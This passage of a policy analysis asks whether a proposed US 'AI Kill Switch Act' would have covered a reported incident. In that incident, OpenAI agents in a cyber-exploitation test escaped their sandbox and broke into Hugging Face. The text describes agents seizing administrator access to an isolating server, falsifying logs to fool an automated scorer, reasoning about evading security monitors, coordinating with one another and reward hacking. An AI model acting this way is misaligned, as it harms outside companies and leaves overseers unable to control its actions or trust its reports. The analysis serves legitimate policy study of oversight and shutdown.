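The press release names only GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already said that a more capable pre-release model was also involved. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* mentioned both. On 23 July the sponsors could not have known that the pre-release model had done most of the damage, but they knew it existed. They may have chosen GPT-5.6 Sol because people might recognise the name. Naming only that model made the attack look like the failure of a commercial product.

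The sponsors wrote that the bill would also address future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". But the attack came from an internal test, and the bill excludes events during structured testing. Tom's Hardware noticed this on the day of the announcement and concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. This weakens the release's claim that the bill addresses the problems caused by the attack.

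Lieu's August article is more accurate. It refers to OpenAI's "most advanced" model instead of naming GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes how agents shared flaws and strategies with one another, which OpenAI had revealed nine days earlier. Its figure of "tens of thousands of actions" is higher than Hugging Face's partial count of 17,613. Lieu also wrote that the model was looking for the answer key, which was still OpenAI's own explanation at the time.

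### The bill's supporters and the 86% poll

Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill in the press release: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The list of supporters at the end of the release omits the Future of Life Institute and gives its representative's job title, "AI and National Security Lead", as if it were an organisation. The BBC repeated the mistake.

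The groups supported the bill for somewhat different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can control their agents will release them faster and win more customers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited national security and controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. Connor Leahy of ControlAI wanted to go further and called the bill a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction.

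None of the five endorsements in the release mentions the attack on Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI even praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", which is strange given that OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented cyber incident" two days before the release. He may not have considered the attack a crisis, or the groups may have written their endorsements before the disclosure and Lieu's office may have added the paragraph about the attack later. Americans for Responsible Innovation did mention the attack in its own statement, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, in which MacKenzie wrote that the bill "follows on the heels of" it.

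The sponsors also cited a poll, writing that 86% of voters support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". Lieu repeated the figure in August. The figure is real, but the question was much vaguer. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the pollsters asked people whether they agreed that "There should be a guaranteed “off switch” for the most powerful AI systems." Six per cent disagreed and 9% were unsure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans.

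The question did not mention a legal duty on companies, a government power to order a shutdown or any cost. The pollsters' own report, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the item "did not specify a mechanism". The question also gave no argument against the idea, and people readily agree with a statement that sounds sensible and has no stated drawback. When the same survey gave arguments for and against government safety testing of AI models, support for testing was 59%. Most voters probably like the idea of an off switch, but the poll does not show that 86% support this bill.

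The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It describes its work as independent, but it appears to have close ties to one of the bill's supporters. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, which covers a January survey, Beall of the AI Policy Network refers to "our polling".

The fieldwork took place on 10 and 11 June, before the Commerce directive and a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers were not a reaction to either event. Advocates were evidently already thinking about an off switch.

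### Where the idea came from

Saying that the attack triggered the bill could mean that it gave the sponsors the idea, shaped the text, decided when they introduced it or supplied their public argument. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

The idea was older than the attack, and part of it goes back at least to 2023. That year, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out in *Deployment corrections* how a developer could respond if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the options, which include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities and shutting the model down.

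The bill contains a very similar list and calls its approach a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase is too unusual to be a coincidence. The AI Policy Institute had also cited the 2023 paper in its June report on the poll, in a passage explaining what an off switch could mean, so the term was circulating among groups interested in this kind of law shortly before Lieu had his draft. This does not show who wrote the bill. No group appears to have claimed a part in drafting it, and neither sponsor appears to have said when the work began.

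The 2023 paper may also help explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with dangers that emerge after a company releases a model, so a bill built on their framework would naturally focus on released systems and cover little of what happens inside a laboratory.

Moran had introduced a related bill in late June, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department. In his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he called AI "a powerful engine of innovation" that still needed accountability and human oversight. Beall and Steinhauser endorsed that bill too, so two of the July bill's supporters were working with Moran before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its rogue agents.

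The June bill fits the attack better than the bill the sponsors linked to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers attempts to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. It would apply to any company that trains a sufficiently dangerous model, whether or not the company sells it. Its exception for tests is narrow. A developer could leave behaviour unreported only if a test designed to produce that behaviour was the sole cause, customers were not using the model, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would act the same way once they were.

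OpenAI designed its test to produce attacks on particular programs, not to make agents escape and attack another company, so it would have had trouble using that exception. A seven-day rule might have required the company to report its responders' 27 June findings by 4 July, a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Moran's bill would not have let Commerce order OpenAI to shut the models down. The July bill would add that power.

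Both bills also allow penalties of up to $2 million a day and investigations outside the United States. Lieu's draft may have borrowed from Moran's, or both may have used standard legal language.

The Commerce directive is more likely than the attack to have prompted the bill. It came a month before the date on the draft, and the bill's range of possible orders addresses Lieu's main complaint about the directive. But this is inferred from the timing and content. Lieu has cited the directive as proof that the bill is needed, which doesn't establish that it led him to start writing the bill.

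### Whether the attack changed the text

The U.S. House of Representatives draft is dated 1:07 p.m. on 13 July. If that is Washington time, it is less than three hours after the last recorded action by an agent against Hugging Face. The draft already included the bill's title, the duty to keep a shutdown capability, the reporting rule, the emergency power and the penalties. It could not have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

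The sponsors had ten days to change the draft before they introduced it, including two days after OpenAI's admission. They appear to have kept its main provisions. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the introduced bill matches the draft on the cost and revenue thresholds, the deadlines, the fines and the exclusion for testing. The official House record also gives the same long title. The sponsors may have made smaller changes, but nothing suggests that they rewrote the bill to deal with the attack.

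The exclusion for testing is the best evidence that the attack did not prompt the bill. Sponsors responding to an attack that began in a test would be unlikely to exclude events that happen during tests. The draft's examples of a loss of control also include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, a more familiar worry in AI safety, but not a model breaking into another organisation's computers. The sponsors seem to have written a bill about dangers that people had been discussing for years and later cited the attack as a recent example. Two days may have been too short to revise the draft, but that would also mean the attack had little effect on the text.

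### Whether the attack decided the date

The attack could have influenced when the bill was introduced. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was likely to get the most attention because of the news. But much of the preparation must have come earlier, since the draft was ready and five groups had agreed to support it. The sponsors might have introduced it that week anyway.

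Lieu's public remarks before the disclosure do not show whether the incident prompted the bill. On 15 July he told an event held by The Hill that he was "still freaked out by AI" and criticised Republican leaders for passing no laws to put guardrails on it. The Hill's report, posted on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's site as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), mentions his views on another AI proposal but not a bill of his own. He may have been saving the announcement, or the subject may not have come up.

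The 13 July draft lists only Lieu as a sponsor. Moran may have joined afterwards, and the attack may have helped persuade him, but drafts do not always list every sponsor, so the omission is weak evidence. The sponsors most likely introduced the bill when they did because it was almost ready and they saw a good moment. Emails between the two offices or with their supporters could show whether they brought the date forward.

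The attack's clearest effect was on the public argument for the bill. It gave the sponsors an example of damage to a real company, one that Lieu could compare to a child doing homework. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on the Commerce directive, a dispute about export controls in which no model had attacked anyone.

### How the press described the link

Most reporters connected the bill to the attack by saying that it came afterward. Semafor wrote that lawmakers had introduced it "after an agent went rogue", and the Washington Examiner's headline was *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. That order is correct, but many readers would assume that the attack prompted the bill.

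News outlets made the connection more directly. In an article that appears on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's site as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), the BBC reported that the sponsors had acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission. Nextgov/FCW presented the bill as a way to prevent similar automated hacks and blamed the attack on ChatGPT, which was not involved. In November, Broadband Breakfast used the heading "The breach behind the bill", although it also noted that the attack had begun in the kind of test that the bill excludes.

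Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* is an exception. Its author, David Ramel, noticed the date on the draft and explained that it came before both companies' disclosures. But the headline errs in the other direction by placing the bill's introduction before the breach. Agents had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July, two days before the date on the draft, and the sponsors did not introduce the bill until 23 July.

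## What would the act require, and would it have covered the incident?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require OpenAI to keep the ability to shut down its most expensive models, probably including models it never released. The bill is much less clear on whether the attack on Hugging Face would have been a "covered incident", the kind that a company must report and that lets DHS issue an order. The attack fits the bill's description of a loss of control, but it came out of a test, and the bill excludes events during "structured testing". The most natural reading of that exclusion leaves the attack out, though a reasonable argument can be made that the attack would be covered. Adding one definition to the bill would settle the question.

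### The draft and the introduced bill

The introduced bill appears to keep the main provisions of the 13 July draft. A summary of the bill by PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, also lists the same deadlines for appeals and grace period for minor violations. But even a small change in wording could matter, because so much depends on a few phrases.

The bill would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the law that created DHS. The secretary of homeland security would hold the new powers and exercise them through the director of CISA.

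### What companies would have to do

CISA would write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear, for example, whether the term includes halting a model's training as well as its use. OpenAI had to do both in July, when it stopped "all training and inference" involving the research model. The power to suspend accounts would help against a customer misusing a public model, but no customer was behind the July agents.

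CISA would also have to consider requiring a wider range of responses, matched to how serious and urgent a risk is. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model down, limiting access to it or giving it less computing power. A company might also disable one capability, suspend the model, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to weigh the danger of such measures disrupting critical infrastructure. It would have to consider these responses but not require them, so the final rules might contain nothing beyond the four basic abilities.

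The timetable is odd because companies might have to build the kill switch before the government publishes any advice on how to build it. CISA's binding rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but its voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are not due until day 180.

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The draft does not list what the report must contain, though CISA could presumably specify this in its rules. Any non-public information in the report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A report from OpenAI would therefore have informed DHS but not necessarily Hugging Face's customers or the public.

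### What the government could do

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A credible risk of an incident would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could go as far as a full shutdown. DHS would not need a judge's approval. The draft sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one after the company has fixed the problem.

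The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of how it has been running), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or another technical review. DHS would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the draft gives no deadline.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. A model could therefore be offline for a week before the company got an answer from the same department that had issued the order. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft doesn't address whether that court could suspend the order while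 it considered the case, but federal appeals courts generally can.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a company to fall under the bill. Before imposing a fine, DHS would have to offer a hearing and consider good faith and voluntary disclosure. A minor violation or technical defect that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it would not count. CISA could also issue subpoenas and ask the attorney general to sue.

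In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. This bill is fairly clear about who would trigger the switch, but the answers to the other two questions depend on its definitions, several of which are hard to apply to the July attack.

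### Is OpenAI a covered entity?

To be covered, an entity must meet three conditions. It must operate a covered technology, or a system that includes one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. And, together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

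OpenAI sells access to its models and earns billions of dollars a year, so the bill seems to cover it, but it is unclear whether "such technology" means all of its expensive models together or each one separately. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have reached the public only in 2026, so it would have had no revenue in 2025. If each model had to pass the revenue test on its own, the bill would not cover a developer's newest and most capable models until at least the year after their release.

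The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that. A court would probably add the revenue together, and CISA could remove the doubt by revising the definition, which the bill allows. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity.

### Is an unreleased model covered technology?

The bill defines covered technology as any AI system whose developer used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, as determined by the secretary. Cost is the only criterion, so the definition includes systems that no one outside the company can use.

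OpenAI has described its internal-only research model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" but has not published what either model cost. A leading developer's main model could easily cost more than $100 million, so the research model probably would too. But "scale" might refer to the model's size rather than the computing power used to train it.

The draft also doesn't specify how to count the cost of training a variant. The third model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. It was probably covered if the cost of the shared early training counts towards every variant, but might not have been if only the cost of the additional training counts.

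The draft bill's wording is broad enough to include an internal prototype. A company must offer technology to third parties to be covered, but once it qualifies, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". Broadband Breakfast interpreted the bill more narrowly, reporting that covered systems are those offered to third parties. OpenAI could also argue that the bill is about products, because the definition of a covered entity links operating, selling and earning money from the same technology. But the drafters made outside access a condition for companies and left it out of the definition of technology, which favours the broader interpretation.

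The question would matter less to whether a covered incident had occurred, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI might argue that its test copy, which had fewer safeguards, was a different system from the one it sold, but this argument would be weak because both were the same underlying model. But if GPT-5.6 Sol were the only covered model, DHS might have had no power over the model that did most of the damage.

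The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would have applied to OpenAI whether or not the attack was a covered incident, so the testing exclusion does not affect that duty.

### Which kind of covered incident fits?

One of the bill's four kinds of covered incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology. OpenAI has not reported that any agent resisted when responders began stopping the tests on 19 July. Agents had got back into the package server after staff repaired it, but this was not interference with a model's shutdown because the server was not an AI model. On 27 June, agents had no shutdown instruction to resist because the on-call staff had advised that the test could continue.

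Another kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. On the published evidence, the incident does not meet this part of the definition. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", but nobody died and neither company has published a figure for its losses. The draft doesn't specify whose losses count, so OpenAI's own could count, and they may have been large, since it rebuilt part of its research environment and slowed its work.

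The act's provision on concealment comes closer to covering the incident. It applies when a model hides a capability, intention or action from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and it sets no minimum amount of harm. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, mainly to fool the automated scorer. It is debatable whether the scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism, since its main job is to mark answers. ExploitGym's check for cheating is more like monitoring, but OpenAI was not running it.

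The concealment may also have failed. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and the draft bill covers concealment but does not mention attempts. The case for coverage would be stronger if an agent successfully hid from either company's security systems. Some agents reasoned about getting past those systems. The bill does not require the monitoring mechanism to belong to the model's developer, so deceiving Hugging Face's systems could count.

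The incident fits best as a loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A strict reader could object that the agents were mostly trying to pass their test, which OpenAI did intend, and that only their methods were wrong. On that view, most reward hacking would not be a loss of control.

The bill's own examples count against such a strict interpretation, because most of them are methods rather than ultimate goals. They include a model disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

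OpenAI's agents matched at least one of the examples and probably two. They made themselves administrators of a server meant to isolate them, which comes close to changing safety restrictions without permission. They also exceeded instructions limiting them to one flaw in one program. The draft does not define a high-stakes context, but the production systems of a platform many developers depend on should qualify. OpenAI has not reported that any agent obtained its own weights. Some agents gave up on their own tests to help the others, which would count as pursuing an unintended goal even on the strict view.

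Without the testing exclusion, then, the attack on Hugging Face would very probably have been a covered incident.

### The argument that the testing exclusion applies

The draft uses the words "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" twice, once to limit all four kinds of covered incident and again in the definition of a loss of control. Anyone arguing that the bill covers the attack has to show that neither limit excludes it.

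ExploitGym had set tasks, instructions and a scorer, so it was structured testing in any ordinary sense. The test was still running when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and most of them were looking for something that would help them pass. If "outside of" refers to what the model was doing at the time, the attack was part of the test, even though the test had gone badly wrong.

Moran's June bill gives this argument a little more support. Part of its House text concerns models that try to move their own weights "outside of a testing environment", which describes a place. Lieu's draft refers to testing itself, which suggests an activity. The difference is only weak evidence of what Lieu meant, because the two texts may have had different drafters who never compared them.

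### The argument that the test ended at the sandbox

The argument that the act would have covered the attack starts with the bill's definition of red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find an AI system's flaws or risks. Hugging Face's production servers were not a simulation or an environment that OpenAI controlled, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. On this view, nothing the agents did after leaving the sandbox counted as red-teaming.

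This argument is weakened because the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming. ExploitGym may not count as red-teaming, which usually means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses, because it measured how well models could attack other software. OpenAI could instead argue that it was "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. The bill describes red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain extra requirements, which implies that other structured testing need not meet them.

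DHS could answer that "other structured testing" means testing of broadly the same kind as red-teaming, since courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the more specific term next to it. A controlled environment is an important part of what makes red-teaming safe. DHS could add that a law about models escaping human control would make little sense if it ignored a model that escaped from a test and attacked another company.

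That is a good argument about what the law ought to do, but the wording still favours OpenAI, so the exclusion would probably apply. But DHS would decide first, and its order would take effect while the company appealed, so OpenAI might have had to obey for some time even if it eventually won. Judges would not have to accept DHS's interpretation, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires them to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

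### Would training runs count as tests?

The exclusion less clearly covers the events of May. The agent that attacked the package server over a spreadsheet on 8 May was in a training run, as was the one that left a note there on 12 May. Training resembles testing because the model attempts tasks and receives scores, but its purpose is to change the model rather than measure it. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins. OpenAI said this happened during an "unrelated research workload" and did not describe the workload as a test.

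If training is not structured testing, the bill might oddly cover an agent's failed attack on a server inside OpenAI but not the successful break-in at Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether the model involved on 8 May cost enough to develop for the bill to apply, because OpenAI has not said which model it was.

Covering every such event would also be impractical. The bill's definition of a loss of control sets no minimum amount of harm, so read literally, the bill could require a report to DHS every time an expensive model in training pursued a goal its developer had not intended. OpenAI's review after the incident examined "millions of model rollouts", each a complete attempt at a task, and found that cheating had increased during training.

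Ordinary safety tests would create the same problem if the bill didn't exclude them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, at rates of 8–14%. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs involved attacking a system other than the intended target. If every case could lead to a government order, companies would have a reason to test their models less. The sponsors needed some exclusion, but theirs doesn't distinguish cheating inside a sandbox from breaking into another company.

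CISA could not fix this alone. The bill would require it to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology every year, considering factors such as a model's capabilities and how the company deploys it. CISA could use this power to make clear that the bill covers unreleased models, or to change the revenue threshold. The bill would give it no similar power over the definition of a covered incident. CISA could publish its own interpretation of "structured testing", but a court could reject it.

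### When would the 15 days have started?

If the exclusion had not applied, OpenAI's reporting deadline would have depended on when it became aware of a covered incident, and there are four plausible dates for that. OpenAI gives only an approximate date for what its internal team saw in late May.

| Possible date of awareness | What staff at OpenAI had learned | Report due | What was happening by then |
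|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. | 10 June | The break-in at Hugging Face was still a month away. |
| 27 June | Responders had traced network scanning to ExploitGym and worked out how agents were using the package server. | 12 July | Agents had administrator access at Hugging Face. |
| 5 July | Responders had found that agents had taken over the package server. | 20 July | The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. |
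| 20 July | OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. | 4 August | OpenAI had publicly admitted its role two weeks earlier. |

Of these four dates, only the one in May would have put the reporting deadline before the break-in. If the 15 days had started on 27 June, the report would have been due on the second day of the attack. OpenAI could have reported earlier, but the bill would not have required it to. A report on the attack on Hugging Face itself would have been due two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed it.

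The draft does not specify whose awareness counts. OpenAI says the leaders of its July response did not know about the message board, though other employees did. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, particularly if they are responsible for dealing with the problem. This makes 27 June and 5 July difficult to dismiss, because investigating such alerts was the responders' job. The case for 26 May is weaker, because the team that noticed the activity may have had no reason to consider it a reportable incident.

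It is also unclear whether the deadline starts when a company knows the facts or only when it realises that they amount to a covered incident. In the second case, a company could delay the deadline by taking longer to reach that conclusion. OpenAI would have had less room to do this after the 5 July discovery than after the earlier ones, because responders had found an unauthorised administrator account on the server that was supposed to isolate the agents. But this compromise also came from an ExploitGym test, so OpenAI could still have relied on the testing exclusion. The exclusion is least likely to excuse the possible breach of the May deadline, provided the activity the team saw was not itself part of a test.

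The maximum fine would have depended on when the 15 days started. If OpenAI had filed a report on 21 July, when it publicly disclosed the incident, the report would have been nine days late counting from 27 June, with a maximum fine of about $18 million. Counting from 26 May, it would have been 41 days late, with a maximum of about $82 million. In setting the actual fine, DHS would have had to consider whether OpenAI had acted in good faith.

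### What commentators and the sponsors have said

Most commentators who looked at the exclusion concluded that it would keep the attack outside the bill's emergency power. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* was the most definite, stating that the episode "would fall outside the law entirely". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the attack "may not itself qualify for a shutdown order". Tom's Hardware had reached much the same view on the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

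TechRepublic's caution seems right. Neither it nor HotHardware discussed the bill's definition of red-teaming, which supports the best argument that the act would have covered the attack. HotHardware also described the episode as "contained within a deliberate evaluation", but it is disputed whether the attack stayed within the evaluation.

HotHardware defended the exclusion by arguing that nobody wants to punish companies for stress-testing their own models. This is a good reason to exempt what happens inside a test, but a much weaker one for exempting damage to a company that never agreed to take part. Requiring a report also isn't a punishment, and Congress could require reports about failed tests without letting DHS order a shutdown after each one.

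Neither Lieu nor Moran appears to have responded publicly to the objection. Their references to "deployed" models suggest they mainly had released products in mind, so they may have intended to exclude tests. But in a press release from Lieu's office, one of the bill's supporters described it as closing the gap in the law for any powerful system that "slips out of human control". That description would include a system that slipped out during a test.

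### Wording that would settle the question

Moran's phrase "outside of a testing environment" would bring the break-in under the bill, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's testing environment. The phrase might not cover the earlier takeover of the package server, which OpenAI had included in its test set-up. In that case, DHS could have learned about the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in June.

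Another approach is to exempt only behaviour that a test was meant to produce. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a clause on deceptive models that makes an exception only for "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". California's law on advanced AI (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) has a similar exception. The FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control has no testing exception, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox.

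If Lieu and Moran exempted only behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, their bill would probably cover the attack. OpenAI designed its test to elicit exploits against assigned programs, not a break-in at another company. But developers could argue about how broadly to describe a test's purpose. OpenAI has said that ExploitGym prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation", so its lawyers could claim that phrase describes much of what the agents did.

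The simplest solution would be to define "structured testing". Congress could limit the term to testing inside a controlled environment and say that it excludes actions against outside computer systems without their owners' consent. Both versions of the exclusion use the term, so one definition would change both. An agent that cheated inside its sandbox would remain exempt, but the attack on Hugging Face would count as a covered incident.

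If Congress wanted the opposite result, it could exempt all conduct "arising from" structured testing, wherever it took place. Developers would then know that an escape from a test would not trigger the reporting duty or a DHS order, however much damage it caused.

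## Would a government shutdown power have changed the outcome?

A government shutdown power would probably not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and nobody knew until 20 July that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, so nobody could have ordered the company to stop them. The act might have helped indirectly by making staff report the early break-ins to people outside their own team. It might also have made the shutdown of OpenAI's research models in late July faster and more complete. The shutdown power would matter more if a company knew about a danger and refused to act.

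### What the act would have added at each point

Suppose the act had been in force since the spring, CISA had finished its rules, and the testing exclusion had not applied.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run. They could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary. Requiring OpenAI to have an off switch would not have changed that advice. DHS would probably not have known enough to overrule them, because OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report what its responders had found.

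Federal officials were talking to OpenAI around that time about the public release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited access to that model on 26 June, the same day agents in its tests took over the package server. The government had some influence over OpenAI's products but apparently could not see its internal research.

The restart after 5 July was a better opportunity. By then, responders knew that agents had taken over the package server, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and restarted it in the same way, the attack might just have happened sooner.

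DHS could have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests off, but it would have had less than six days to do so, between the discovery on 5 July and the first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI would have had to report the discovery long before its 20 July deadline. Officials can move quickly once they decide to act. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department's June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company withdrew both models within hours. But in July, officials would have had to recognise a danger that the leaders of OpenAI's own response had missed.

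A shutdown would have worked during the attack, from 11 to 13 July, because the models were running on OpenAI's computers even when their agents controlled servers at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the models, the programs they had planted would have received no new instructions. Hugging Face would still have had to remove those programs and replace its stolen passwords. But DHS could not have sent an order, because it would not have known which company to send it to.

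A report from OpenAI might have helped identify the attacker sooner. If OpenAI had reported its June findings on 12 July, the government would have had one part of the evidence. It received another part when Hugging Face, whose investigators found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records, went to law enforcement. Officials might have connected the two before 20 July. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face but could have prevented the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. It would have required quick cooperation between CISA and the FBI, which the draft bill does not mention.

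OpenAI had stopped the tests by 20 July, so an order to stop them then would have added nothing. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have made more difference, because OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last known copy from the research model's family. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. The company could stop individual runs in July, but it apparently lacked a quick way to stop all runs of one type.

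An order would also have required CISA to verify the shutdown, and an inspection might have found the last copy earlier. There is no evidence that this copy did any harm in the meantime, so the benefit would have been greater certainty that the shutdown was complete.

### Was a switch what OpenAI lacked?

OpenAI's main problem was failing to recognise what was happening. Forlini similarly wrote that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI's new rules also support this view. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

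Defenders of the bill can reply that a reporting duty would have helped OpenAI recognize the incident. The responders would have had to ask whether the law covered what they had found, which would probably have brought in lawyers and senior managers. Anyone preparing a report for DHS after 5 July would have had good reason to collect the earlier sightings of the message board. OpenAI's leaders might then have understood that repairing the server was not enough.

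This is the best argument that the act would have changed the outcome, but it assumes that people who had misjudged the danger would have recognized that the law required a report. The threat of a shutdown order could also encourage a company to interpret its reporting duty narrowly. A separate duty to report near misses, without the risk of a shutdown order, would reduce that problem.

The argument that the bill would have helped preserve evidence is weaker. CFO Dive listed keeping records for investigations among the bill's requirements, but in the draft the specific duty to preserve model weights and telemetry begins only after DHS issues an order. OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage and the research models without such an order. A legal duty would have made preservation less dependent on OpenAI's choices, but it would not have given outside investigators the right to run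 the preserved model, which METR and Redwood could not do.

A shutdown order would be most useful against an unwilling company. One possible example is from June, when the administration asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in a model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Even if Sacks was right, the bill might not have applied, because it requires a covered incident.

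OpenAI cooperated once it understood what its agents had done. In August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to its post. But the company could reverse that decision at any time. A shutdown power would protect the public if another company, or OpenAI under different pressures, decided that stopping was too expensive.

### Who would control the switch?

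Critics on both sides of politics worry about giving this power to the government. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the secretary of homeland security answers to President Trump, whose administration had blacklisted Anthropic from federal use. Anthropic had refused to let its Claude models power autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and was suing over the blacklisting. The government could use a shutdown order to punish a company in a dispute like this while presenting the order as a safety measure.

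Jeff Charles warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That exaggerates what the draft allows, since DHS would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. But DHS would make that determination itself, and the bill's definition of a loss of control is broad enough to be abused.

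Rozenshtein's argument about the June directive partly answers this question. He thinks the government already has a plausible legal basis for shutting down some AI models, but no proper standards for doing so. Export controls cover technology as well as physical goods, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, without first inviting public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirmed that Commerce had used this kind of letter.

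The legal basis depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model online never receive its weights, so controlling the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people who might be needed to fix the problem. The government could also argue that some answers contain information for building or using cyberweapons. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify, since export controls have not traditionally covered access to software running on American servers. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to some remote access.

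An essay from the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical about controlling access to models. It argues that the mere possibility of learning how a model works by using it should not count as receiving the technology. It compares this to compiled software, which the rules on sharing technology with foreigners exclude even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code.

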